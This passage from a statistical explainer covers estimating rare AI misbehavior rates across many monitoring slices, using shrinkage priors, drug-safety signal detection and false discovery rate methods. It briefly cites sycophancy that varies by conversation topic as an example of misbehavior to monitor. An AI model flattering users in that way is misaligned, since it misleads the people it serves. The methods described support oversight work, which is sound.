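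Dong and colleagues also describe drawbacks. The assumptions about individual outcomes are hard to check, and the count model pulled estimates toward the county averages more strongly than the Fay–Herriot model did. The analyst must also account for how the sample was drawn. The Kenyan survey oversampled urban clusters, where antenatal care was more common, so a model that ignored this overestimated how common it was. A company that grades long conversations more often than short ones would need a similar adjustment if the AI model misbehaves more in long ones.

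### Tests on AI models

Fogliato and colleagues appear to have run the first broad test of composite estimates on language models. They used four small open models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, and a dozen sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and common sense. Each analysis covered from 40 to more than 200 subgroups, defined by topic, by task or by software that grouped similar questions. The researchers drew small samples 1,000 times, each time estimating each model's accuracy in every subgroup and comparing the results with its accuracy on the full dataset.

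On average, the composite estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression estimates. The composite estimates' 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those of the direct estimates, and in most cases contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time.

A second experiment gave all subgroups the same number of questions. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of the direct estimates, as a median across datasets. Values below 1 mean the method had lower error than the direct estimates.

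| Questions per subgroup | Regression | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions per subgroup, the regression estimates were much worse than the direct ones, but the composite estimates were still better than both. However, on one set of text-generation tasks with exact answers, where the direct estimates were already very precise, the composite estimates had a mean squared error 60% higher than the direct ones.

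The narrower intervals also have a weaker guarantee. A standard 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time in each subgroup, while the composite intervals achieve this only on average across subgroups, so they may miss the true value far more often in a few unusual subgroups. Fogliato and colleagues warn that overlooking this when testing hypotheses about particular subgroups can lead to unsupported conclusions. A company shouldn't clear a slice merely because its composite interval excludes a high failure rate.

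*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models, which can have more than two levels, to test results. In one example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took two coding tests and two reasoning tests, each with between 257 and 3,498 questions. The analysis links each test to its domain and each domain to the AI model, so a result on one reasoning test also affects the estimate for the other.

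Another example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting and 11,650 attempts in all. The agents usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. An ordinary binomial model predicts fewer of these extreme results. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model did better than the binomial on WAIC, a score that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. Misbehavior may clump in the same way if a few prompts cause most of the failures. In that case, 200 responses to ten prompts would contain much less information than 200 responses to 200 different prompts.

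Luettgau and colleagues expect the framework to give stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per test. They give examples of how to build the models but don't compare the estimates with known true rates, so the examples can't show how much the models improve accuracy.

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) addresses the shortage of human labels. Its method starts with the PPI++ estimate for each slice, which combines human and machine labels, and moves it toward the slice's average machine label. The weight on the PPI++ estimate is ω / (ω + its variance), which has the same form as A / (A + D), with the average machine label replacing the regression prediction. The method chooses a single ω for all slices by minimizing an estimate of the total squared error.

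Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on the average star rating of each of 200 Amazon food products and the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122 groups. They treated 20% of the labels as known, hid the rest and repeated this with 200 random splits. For the reviews, they used a language model as it was and a version they had trained further on reviews of other products. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

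| Method | Reviews, original model | Reviews, further trained | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels only | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Machine labels only | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

Adaptive shrinkage had the lowest average error in all three tests, whether the machine labels were good or bad. Compared with using the known labels alone, it improved the estimates for 71%, 81% and 67% of the groups respectively. The other groups' estimates did not improve, and some may have got worse.

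Using a single ω could be a problem for a company whose grader is much worse in one slice than elsewhere. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly flags 4% of good responses in one slice. Suppose every slice has twenty human labels and a very large number of machine labels. With the best ω for all 1,000 slices, the method would on average estimate a failure rate of about 1.1% in an ordinary slice, 3.1% in the bad slice and 3.3% in the misgraded one. PPI++ alone would be right on average in every slice, but very noisy with only twenty human labels.

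None of these tests measured rare misbehavior. Fogliato and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues estimated how often AI models answer questions or complete tasks correctly, and Li and Ignatiadis didn't evaluate AI models. Correct answers are common enough that even a small sample usually contains some. At a failure rate of 0.5%, however, most slices have one failure or none, so borrowing information may not reduce average squared error by 30%. The reduction could be larger if the slices are nearly alike, but a company looking for one bad slice cares little about average error. Fogliato and colleagues advise against minimizing the average if only some of the subgroups matter.

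### Predicting misbehavior in a slice

Good predictors (*covariates*) make the synthetic estimate more accurate and so reduce A. In the refusal example, a covariate that explained three quarters of the variance between slices would cut A from 9 to 2.25. The typical error in the small slice would then fall from 2.4 points to 1.4 without any more grading.

Finding such covariates may be hard. Fogliato and colleagues gave their regression four kinds of information: which AI model had answered, how confident it was, which task the questions came from, and a numerical summary of their text. Leaving out the model's identity or its confidence did the most harm. Leaving out the task or the text made little difference, and the regression predicted similar accuracy for a given AI model on every task. In Kenya, using population, night-time lighting, vegetation and travel time to a clinic as covariates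 also barely changed the estimates for small areas.

For misbehavior, the cases above suggest some candidates. Sycophancy varied with the topic of conversation in Anthropic's data, and the goblin metaphors depended on the personality the user had selected. Other plausible candidates are the amount of training data in a language, the AI model's average confidence, the slice's failure rate under an earlier version of the model, and the share of responses the grader flags in a much larger sample. The last of these is risky because, as noted above, it also predicts where the grader makes mistakes.

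A company can also estimate a slice's rate using the rates in related slices. In small area estimation, *spatial models* assume that neighboring districts tend to have similar rates. Rao and Rao describe work in Africa where this assumption greatly improved the estimates even though the available covariates, such as satellite images, were weak. Slices of AI traffic can be neighbors by language or topic instead of location. Tagalog medical questions, for example, are close to other Tagalog questions and to medical questions in other languages. Dong and colleagues use simpler nested models, which give each county its own average and move the estimate for a small area toward that average instead of the national one. A company could similarly move its estimate for each topic within a language toward the average for that language.

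A very flexible regression could fit the direct estimates exactly, including their random errors, and so appear more accurate than it is. To prevent this, Fogliato and colleagues split the data in two, fit the regression to one half, use it to predict the other, and then repeat with the halves swapped.

### Checking the model

The company doesn't know the true rates, so it can't directly measure the error in its estimates. Dong and colleagues suggest adding up the estimates for small areas and comparing the total with the direct estimate for the whole country, which is usually reliable. A large difference suggests a mistake, but agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because errors in different areas can cancel out. They also recommend plotting the composite estimates against the direct ones to see whether the model has removed too much of the variation.

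Choosing between two statistical models requires a more formal test. Leaving out whole slices and predicting them is a poor one, according to Kawano and colleagues, because it tests how well a model predicts slices without data, while the aim is to improve the estimates for slices that have some. They propose *data thinning*, which splits the information in every slice into a training part and a test part:

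1. Choose the share of information to use for training, ε, such as 60%.
2. In each slice, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean ε × the direct estimate and variance ε(1 − ε)D. This is the training part. Subtract it from the direct estimate to get the test part.
3. Divide the training part by ε and the test part by 1 − ε. The results are two independent estimates of the same true rate, with variances D/ε and D/(1 − ε).
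4. Fit the statistical model to the training estimates, and average the squared gaps between its results and the test estimates.
5. Subtract the average of D/(1 − ε), which is the share of the squared gaps that comes from noise in the test estimates.

In the small slice of the refusal example, the direct estimate is 16% and D is 18. With ε at 60%, the random draw has a mean of 9.6. If the draw is 9.0, the training estimate is 9.0/0.6, or 15%, and the test estimate is 7.0/0.4, or 17.5%. The training estimate has a variance of 30, so the model gives it a weight of 9/39 and estimates 11.2%. The squared gap between the model's estimate and the test estimate is about 40, and subtracting 18/0.4, or 45, gives an estimated squared error of −5. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate from a single slice is noisy, and only the average across many slices is informative.

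Kawano and colleagues prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of the error of a model fitted to the thinned data. The company wants the error of a model fitted to all the data, which is lower. A small ε widens this difference, especially for complex models, and so unfairly favors simple ones. A large ε leaves little information for testing, which makes the result noisy. Kawano and colleagues recommend setting ε between 50% and 70%. In simulations with US census survey data, thinning was competitive with established model-selection methods and gave more stable results across survey designs.

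The method assumes that the direct estimates are roughly normal and that D is known, and rare failures violate both assumptions. In a slice with no failures and an estimated variance of zero, the training and test parts are both zero, so a model that predicts zero has no measured error there. A company with access to the individual responses can avoid this by randomly assigning 60% of them to training and 40% to testing, then checking how well the fitted beta-binomial model predicts the number of failures in the test set. Responses from the same user or prompt should go in the same set. Both checks average over all the slices, so a model can still pass while badly underestimating the failure rate in one of them.

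## When shrinkage hides the slice that is bad

An estimate that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for an unusual slice. Suppose the company in the running example fits the Fay–Herriot model, predicts a failure rate of 0.5% for every slice, and assumes that true rates typically differ from this prediction by 0.25 percentage points. A is then 0.0625 and D is about 0.249, so the direct estimate gets a weight of 20%. In an average week the bad slice has five failures, for a direct estimate of 2.5%. That is 2 points above the prediction, but only a fifth of the difference is kept, so the final estimate is 0.9%. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.46% to 1.34%, well below the true rate of 2.5%.

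This model reduces the total squared error over all slices, the usual measure of accuracy, by about 95%. Its estimates for the 999 ordinary slices are typically off by 0.1 points instead of 0.5, but the squared error in the bad slice more than doubles.

The true spread is about 0.06 points, smaller than the assumed 0.25. Using it would shrink the estimate for the bad slice further, to 0.53%. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the errors of shrunken estimates roughly cancel out across groups but not within any particular group.

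When all slices are the same size, this kind of shrinkage doesn't change their order, so a company that investigates the ten worst slices will pick the same ten with or without it. Shrinkage does harm when the company compares the estimates with a fixed limit. A slice needs at least six failures for its shrunken estimate to exceed 1%, and the bad slice has that many in only 38% of weeks. Shrinkage can also change the order if slices differ in size. A slice with 22 failures in 2,000 responses has a direct estimate of 1.1% and a shrunken estimate of 0.93%, so after shrinkage it would rank above the bad slice.

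The cause is the model's *prior*, the distribution of true rates that it assumes before using a slice's own data. The Fay–Herriot prior is normal, which makes large deviations extremely improbable. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a true rate of 2.5% is eight standard deviations from the prediction. The model therefore attributes four fifths of every deviation to chance, however large the deviation is. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) points out that two areas with the same sampling variance get the same weight, even if one has an unusual true rate and the other only appears unusual because of noise. The beta-binomial model has the same weakness, because its weight depends on the number of responses and not on how many failed.

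### Heavy-tailed priors

One remedy is a prior under which most slices lie very close to the prediction and a few lie far away. Statisticians call such a prior heavy-tailed. A well-known example is the *horseshoe*, which gives every slice effect its own variance:

slice effect ~ Normal(0, τ²λ²)

All slices share the same τ, which pulls them toward the prediction. Each slice has its own λ, drawn from a distribution (the half-Cauchy) that mostly produces modest values but occasionally a huge one. The direct estimate gets the weight

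τ²λ² / (τ²λ² + D)

This weight has the same form as A / (A + D), but the model estimates λ partly from the slice's own result. A slice with a very large excess gets a large λ and keeps nearly all of the excess. If τ² equals D, the weight's prior distribution is U-shaped, with its density highest near 0 and 1, and this horseshoe shape gives the prior its name.

For a slice very far from the prediction, Bhadra and Polson prove that the estimate is approximately

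direct estimate − 2D / (direct estimate − prediction)

Under a horseshoe prior, the correction shrinks as a slice's excess failure rate grows, whereas under a normal prior it grows in proportion to the excess. If a slice had ten failures in 200 responses, a direct estimate of 5%, the estimate would be about 4.9% with the horseshoe prior and 1.4% with the normal prior.

Five failures are a harder case. With τ at roughly the size that Bhadra and Polson's theory suggests for one exceptional slice in 1,000, the horseshoe keeps about a quarter of the excess and gives an estimate of about 1.0%, hardly more than the normal prior does. Some shrinkage is justified, since three or four ordinary slices also reach five failures each week. In fact, this version of the horseshoe shrinks the estimate too little, because it treats the direct estimates as normally distributed. Five failures are four standard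 errors above the prediction. If the estimates were normal, a given ordinary slice would reach that level about once in 33,000 weeks, but it actually does so about once in 280 weeks.

Bhadra and Polson compared the horseshoe with two other priors in simulations of 49 areas on a grid. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the direct estimates' error.

| True differences between areas | Normal prior | Spatial smoothing | Horseshoe |
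|---|---|---|---|
| Six exceptional areas, no others | 66% | 69% | 42% |
| Smooth changes across the map | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Independent, normally distributed | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The horseshoe did clearly better than the other methods when a few areas were exceptional and worse, by a smaller margin, when none were. Its advantage also depended on how far the exceptional areas were from the prediction. When the six areas differed by only 1 unit, about the size of the noise, all three methods did equally well. At 6 units, spatial smoothing had 2.5 times the horseshoe's error.

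Other methods can do better on real data. In a classic dataset on lip cancer in 56 Scottish districts, where risk changes gradually across the map, spatial smoothing was best at predicting districts left out of the analysis. The horseshoe did slightly worse than predicting the overall average. However, it left five districts almost unshrunk, three with more than three times the expected number of cases and two with half or less. Bhadra and Polson propose using the weight to screen for unusual areas. In simulations with a few exceptional areas, a randomly chosen exceptional area had a higher weight than a randomly chosen ordinary one 95% of the time. Ranking areas by how many standard errors separate the direct estimate from the prediction is simpler and uses much the same information.

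They also write that a corrupted direct estimate can move the horseshoe's result only by a limited amount, but their formula implies the opposite for large errors. It limits the gap between the direct estimate and the final one, so if the direct estimate is badly wrong, the final one will be too. A monitoring company that used a horseshoe prior would therefore protect a badly misgraded slice from shrinkage, just as it would protect a slice with real misbehavior.

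### Mixture priors for counts

A *mixture prior* assumes that there are two or more kinds of slice, and it can work with the number of failures directly. Suppose the company somehow knows that one slice in 1,000 has a failure rate of 2.5% and the others have 0.5%. Five failures are about 60 times as likely in the bad slice as in an ordinary one, but ordinary slices are 999 times as common. The odds that a slice with five failures is bad are therefore 60 to 999, which is a probability of 5.6%. The estimated rate is an average of the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities:

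5.6% × 2.5% + 94.4% × 0.5% = 0.61%

Each additional failure multiplies the odds by about five, so the estimate rises steeply:

| Failures in 200 responses | Direct estimate | Normal prior | Mixture prior | Probability that the slice is bad (mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.90% | 0.61% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 1.10% | 1.72% | 61% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 1.30% | 2.45% | 97.6% |

With five failures, the mixture prior shrinks the estimate more than the normal prior does, because the slice is probably ordinary. With nine, it hardly shrinks the estimate below the bad slice's true rate. (The probability that a slice is ordinary, one minus the last column, is known as the local false discovery rate.)

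A real company would have to estimate how common bad slices are and how often they fail, and a single bad slice provides too little data for that. Drug regulators have far more data. They collect reports of suspected side effects and look for pairs of a drug and a medical event that occur together more often than expected. DuMouchel developed a mixture prior for this task in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), using tables with millions of pairs, most of which had at most one report.

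His method, the *gamma-Poisson shrinker*, compares the number of reports of a pair, N, with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, E. If 1% of all reports mention seizures and a drug has 800 reports, E is 8. The model has two levels:

N ~ Poisson(ratio × E)

ratio ~ a mixture of two gamma distributions

The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and the gamma distribution is defined over positive numbers. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 5 means the drug has five times as many reports of the event as expected.

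With only one gamma distribution, the estimated ratio would be (N + α) / (E + β), where α and β describe the prior. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a pair with one report where 0.01 were expected. The raw ratio is 100, but with α and β both at 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9. A pair with 100 reports where one was expected has the same raw ratio but an estimate of 100.5 / 1.5, or 67.

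A single gamma distribution gives the same weight to every pair with the same E, so it has the same flaw as the normal prior. Adding a second gamma distribution fixes this. One component describes the great majority of pairs, which have ratios near 1, and the other describes the few with a strong association. The analyst chooses the two components' parameters and relative sizes to make the observed counts as probable as possible. A pair's own count then determines which component dominates its estimate, as the number of failures does in the table above.

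In the running example, E is one failure per slice, so five failures give a raw ratio of 5. The company could calculate a different E for each slice from the slice's size and predicted failure rate.

### Missed and false signals in drug safety

The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses a later version of the shrinker because the simple reporting ratio doesn't adjust for small counts or for the number of pairs. The FDA counts a pair as a signal if the lower end of the 90% interval for its ratio is at least 2, according to *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* (Brown, Petronis and colleagues, 2013). This means that, under the model, the ratio must have at least a 95% probability of being above 2.

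This rule produces few chance alarms. In simulations where no drug caused any event, *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* found a false-alarm rate close to zero for the shrinker at its standard cutoff and relatively high rates for the simple ratios. When some associations were real, a larger share of the shrinker's signals were correct, but it detected fewer of those associations than the simple ratios did. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals*, which uses the same kind of score, describes it as the most conservative of the popular methods.

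Shrinkage only reduces false signals that come from chance. Brown and colleagues applied the shrinker and another method to four drugs, using records of about 3.4 million members of nine US health plans. The two methods produced 71 signals at two thresholds, some of them for overlapping diagnoses. An initial review found that most reflected known side effects or confounding. For example, people who take a diabetes drug have more eye disorders because they have diabetes. In AI monitoring, a slice with a poor grader or with users who ask for harmful help more often would cause the same kind of false signal.

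The prior can also have the wrong shape. Tan and colleagues warn that a mixture of two gamma distributions may fit poorly if the table has excess zeros or if strong associations vary a lot in strength. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) proposes mixtures with more components, whose number depends on the data. In simulations, these mixtures detected signals as well as competing methods or better, and often estimated the signals' strength more accurately. Tan and colleagues also report that flexible priors clearly improve estimates of strength but detect signals about as well as older Bayesian methods. A company that only wants to know which slices to investigate may therefore gain little from a more elaborate prior.

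The threshold probably matters more than the choice of statistic. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the European research project PROTECT concluded that regulators can choose between such statistics mainly on practical grounds, such as how easy they are to use and interpret. The threshold determines how early signals appear and how many there are to review.

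### The worst-looking slice

Shrinkage can hide a bad slice, but direct estimates can mislead too. A company doesn't know which slice is bad, so it will naturally look at the one with the highest observed failure rate. That slice has probably had bad luck, so its direct estimate is usually too high. Even if all 1,000 slices had the ordinary failure rate of 0.5%, the worst-looking one would average about 5.5 failures a week, a direct estimate of 2.7%. A standard 95% interval for that slice would exclude 0.5% practically every week.

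Medical researchers face this problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well for all patients. The GALLIUM trial compared two treatments for lymphoma, a blood cancer, in 1,202 patients. Its main result was a *hazard ratio* of 0.66, meaning that the rate of disease progression or death was about a third lower with the new treatment. In a low-risk subgroup with only 40 such events, the hazard ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, although the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the subgroup with several priors and got hazard ratios from 0.68 to 0.89, all of which suggest a benefit.

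No one knows the true effect in that subgroup, so Wolbers and colleagues also simulated similar trials, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients, and worked in all the others. The table compares estimates made without shrinkage to estimates from three kinds of shrinkage. *One-way* models analyze one characteristic at a time, such as region, while *global* models include all characteristics at once and here use a horseshoe prior. Bias is the average error in the log hazard ratio, and a positive bias makes the drug look worse than it is. Coverage is how often the 95% interval contains the true value.

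| Method | Worst-looking subgroup is the right one | Bias, worst-looking subgroup | Coverage, worst-looking subgroup | Bias, truly bad subgroup | Coverage, truly bad subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 51% | 0.29 | 81% | 0.00 | 95% |
| One-way, weakest | 63% | 0.11 | 91% | −0.09 | 93% |
| One-way, strongest | 67% | −0.06 | 93% | −0.22 | 82% |
| Global, strongest | 65% | −0.08 | 89% | −0.24 | 73% |

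Without shrinkage, researchers who focused on the worst-looking subgroup would overstate its hazard ratio by about a third on average. Even weak shrinkage removed more than half of this bias. It also made it more likely that the worst-looking subgroup was the one where the drug failed, because small subgroups with noisy estimates no longer came out worst so often. (In the running example, all slices are the same size, so a normal prior wouldn't have this benefit.)

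The last two columns show the drawback of shrinkage. With the strongest global shrinkage, a drug that had no effect in the bad subgroup would appear to reduce the event rate there by about a fifth, and more than a quarter of the intervals would not contain the true effect. The weakest one-way model seems the best compromise for safety monitoring, since its coverage was above 90% in both cases.

Some forms of shrinkage can also make the bad subgroup harder to find. Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024), in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, ran the same scenario with other methods. The subgroup that looked worst was the bad one in 65% of trials with a horseshoe prior, 51% without shrinkage and only 20% with ridge regression, which penalizes squared differences between subgroups and corresponds to a normal prior. The shape of the prior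 can't fully explain the ridge result, because a global model with a normal prior reached 62% in the 2026 study. A plausible explanation is that the ridge method, which chose its amount of shrinkage by testing its predictions on left-out patients, often removed nearly all the differences between subgroups.

### Intervals for a slice chosen because it stood out

Hoff and Tokdar ask whether an interval can be reliable for a group selected because of its data. They distinguish two guarantees, using the example of a county that tests a sample of students in every school to find one that underperforms. The superintendent may be satisfied if the interval is right 95% of the time on average, whichever school the county selects. The staff of a particular school want it to be right 95% of the time when the county selects their school. Similarly, a company that monitors 1,000 slices may accept the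 first guarantee, while a hospital that uses the model in one of those slices would want the second.

For normally distributed estimates, Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval that meets the second guarantee exactly has an infinite expected width. The problem comes from cases where the top group only just beats the runner-up. A group with a very low true value almost never comes top, but when it does, it nearly always wins narrowly. A narrow win is therefore compatible with extremely low true values, and the interval has to include them. A failure rate can't be negative, so an interval for a slice wouldn't be infinitely wide, but it might reach down almost to zero and so be little help in judging whether the slice is bad.

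Their compromise shrinks the estimates for the other slices but doesn't pull the selected slice toward the average. If the company knew the true rates of the other slices, it could calculate how high the winning estimate tends to be for each possible true rate of the selected slice, and so correct for the selection. It doesn't know those rates, but it can estimate them with a hierarchical model and use the shrunken estimates only to work out the correction.

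In simulations with 50 other groups whose true values were similar, this method kept coverage close to 95% even for a group that would come top less than once in 50,000 tries. When the true values varied more, coverage fell to about 80% in the most extreme cases. The intervals were wider than those from standard corrections, which had much lower coverage for groups that rarely come top. Hoff and Tokdar's results assume normally distributed estimates with known variances, so they don't directly apply to slices with only a few failures. If the company can grade fresh responses from the selected slice, calculating the interval from those alone avoids the selection problem.

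### The probability that a rate exceeds a limit

A shrunken mean combines how bad a slice might be and how likely that is into one number. In the mixture example, the slice fails either 0.5% or 2.5% of the time, and the estimate of 0.61% doesn't show that the higher rate has a probability of 5.6%. The company should therefore choose a limit in advance, such as 2%, and report the *exceedance probability*, the probability that the slice's true rate is above that limit.

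This probability can also differ between slices that have the same shrunken mean. In the earlier refusal example, the model predicts a rate of 10%, and true rates typically differ from that by 3 points. A slice with 8 refusals in 50 responses and a slice with 242 in 2,000 both have a shrunken estimate of 12.0%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 15% is about 11% for the small slice and practically zero for the large one.

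An exceedance probability depends heavily on the prior. Under the normal prior from the start of this example, with a spread of 0.25 points, the probability that a slice with five failures has a true failure rate above 2% is less than one in two million. With nine failures, the probability is still only 0.09%, compared with 97.6% under the mixture prior. The company should use a prior that allows for a few very bad slices, and check how much the probabilities change under other reasonable priors. It also makes sense to show the direct estimate next to the shrunken one, as Wolbers and colleagues recommend for clinical trials.

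The cutoff for action should depend on how much worse it is to ignore a bad slice than to investigate a slice. If it is 20 times as bad, investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability that the slice is bad exceeds 5%. Under the mixture prior, this means following up every slice with five or more failures, which catches the bad slice in 56% of weeks. The 95% cutoff from drug safety would require nine failures, which the bad slice reaches in only about 7% of weeks.

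A slice can have a low probability of being bad even when few of its responses have been graded. Under the same mixture prior, a slice with no data has a 0.1% chance of being bad. Twenty responses without a failure lower this only to 0.07%, while 200 lower it to 0.002%. All three probabilities are far below the cutoff, so the company also needs to report how many responses it graded in each slice.

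## Controlling false alarms when many slices are tested at once

The probabilities from a mixture prior depend on how common bad slices are and how often they fail, and a company rarely knows either number. An older family of methods needs only a p-value for each slice, and that p-value depends on how ordinary slices behave. These methods all use a cutoff to limit false alarms due to chance, but the limit is defined differently in each.

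### The Bonferroni correction

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the slices tested. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, by dividing the level by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, the company flags a slice only if its p-value is at most 0.005%.

The method works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Each ordinary slice has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a false alarm, so 1,000 of them have at most a 5% chance of causing at least one, even if the slices overlap.

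In the running example, seven failures in 200 responses have a p-value of 0.0077% and eight have a p-value of 0.0009%, so a slice needs eight failures to raise an alarm. The bad slice has eight or more in only 13% of weeks. False alarms occur in about 0.9% of weeks, far below the intended 5%, because failures come in whole numbers and a cutoff of seven would cause false alarms in 7.4% of weeks. The 5% limit applies only to one week's tests of slices chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a company that repeats the tests every week or searches the data for suspicious slices.

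Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/1,000, the next smallest with 5%/999 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With 1,000 slices and few bad ones, the two methods hardly differ.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that such strict control suits cases where a single error would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. But when researchers screen many chemicals to find candidate drugs, a false lead mainly creates extra work in the next phase, so they can tolerate a few as long as most leads are real. A company that grades fresh responses from every flagged slice is in a similar position.

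### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. If a company flags no slices in some week, the share for that week counts as zero. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a maximum FDR, q, such as 5% or 10%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
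3. Give each p-value a limit equal to its rank × q / m.
4. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events after treatment. The table shows the nine smallest p-values and the limits at the 5% level.

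| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |

The other six p-values are at least 0.32. Without correction, nine differences would count as significant. Three remain significant after Bonferroni correction and four after Benjamini–Hochberg. The additional one is the difference in deaths, which the trial's investigators emphasized without correcting for the other comparisons.

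A p-value can exceed its own limit and still pass if a larger p-value meets its limit. If the fifth p-value had been 0.0170 and the sixth 0.0190, the sixth would have met its limit of 0.0200, and the procedure would have kept all six results.

The limits come from estimating what share of the results that pass a cutoff are false alarms. With a cutoff of α, chance produces at most m × α false alarms on average, so if r results pass, the estimated share is m × α / r. At a cutoff of 0.0095, this is 15 × 0.0095 / 4, or 3.6%. At 0.0201, it is 15 × 0.0201 / 5, or 6.0%, which is too high. The procedure uses the most lenient cutoff that keeps the estimate at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that the true FDR then never exceeds q if the tests are independent.

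### Comparing the rules on one bad slice

The running example shows what each rule costs. The p-values come from exact binomial tests against the ordinary failure rate of 0.5%.

| Rule | Failures needed | False alarms per week | Chance of flagging the bad slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 5% | 4 | 19 | 74% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 7 if no other slice passes | 0.08 | 24% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 8 | 0.009 | 13% |

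Benjamini–Hochberg does better than Bonferroni here only because its level is 10% instead of 5%. When just one slice stands out, the Benjamini–Hochberg p-value threshold is 10%/1,000, the same as Bonferroni's at 10%. The company could flag slices with six failures only if at least six slices had that many, and slices with five failures only if at least 36 did. These conditions are almost never met when only one slice is bad.

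The procedure is much more useful when many slices are bad. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 slices have a failure rate of 2.5%. About 59 slices then have five or more failures in a typical week, so five failures are enough to flag a slice. The company catches 56% of the bad slices, with about three false alarms among the 59 flags. Bonferroni's cutoff stays at eight failures, so the company would still catch only 13% of the bad slices with it.

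The FDR averages the share of alarms that are false over all weeks, counting weeks with no alarms as zero, so more than 10% of all alarms can be false when the FDR is 10%. With one bad slice, the true FDR in the running example is about 6.5%, but about a quarter of all the slices flagged over many weeks are ordinary, because the company flags nothing in 71% of weeks. Benjamini and Hochberg considered measuring the share only when there is at least one alarm, but no procedure can limit that share, because it is always 100% when every slice is ordinary.

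### The local false discovery rate

A list with a low FDR can still contain doubtful entries. The slices with the most failures are nearly certain to be bad, and they lower the average for slices that barely passed. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes a measure for individual results. It relies on the *two-group model*, in which a proportion p₀ of slices are ordinary and the rest are bad, as in the mixture prior above. The *local false discovery rate* is then:

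p₀ × P(k failures if ordinary) / P(k failures in any slice)

If one slice in 1,000 is bad, this gives the same probabilities as the mixture prior. Replacing "k failures" with "k or more failures" gives a *tail-area* rate, which Benjamini–Hochberg approximately limits.

| Failures | Probability that a slice with exactly this many is ordinary | Probability that a slice with at least this many is ordinary |
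|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 86% |
| 6 | 77% | 59% |
| 7 | 39% | 25% |
| 8 | 11% | 7% |

*Rejoinder* (Efron, 2008), a reply to commentators, supports using the tail-area rate to decide which results go on the list and the local rate to show how certain each one is.

Efron reports a result when its local rate is at most 20%, on the admittedly subjective grounds that higher values risk wasting investigators' time. In the running example, a slice meets that cutoff at eight failures. But Efron's examples include genes that might deserve years of laboratory work, while a company can check a slice by grading a few hundred more responses, so it can reasonably follow up slices with a much higher local rate.

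The two-group model doesn't always require the company to guess how common bad slices are. Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. Each gene has a z-value, which measures the difference between the groups in standard errors. Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where chance alone would put 2.68. The estimated local rate in that range is therefore 2.68/17, or 16%. (A smoothed estimate gives 24%.)

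This works well only when there are enough unusual results to count. In the running example, an average of about 2.98 ordinary slices have exactly five failures each week. The bad slice raises the expected total to 3.16, a difference too small to detect in a single week's data.

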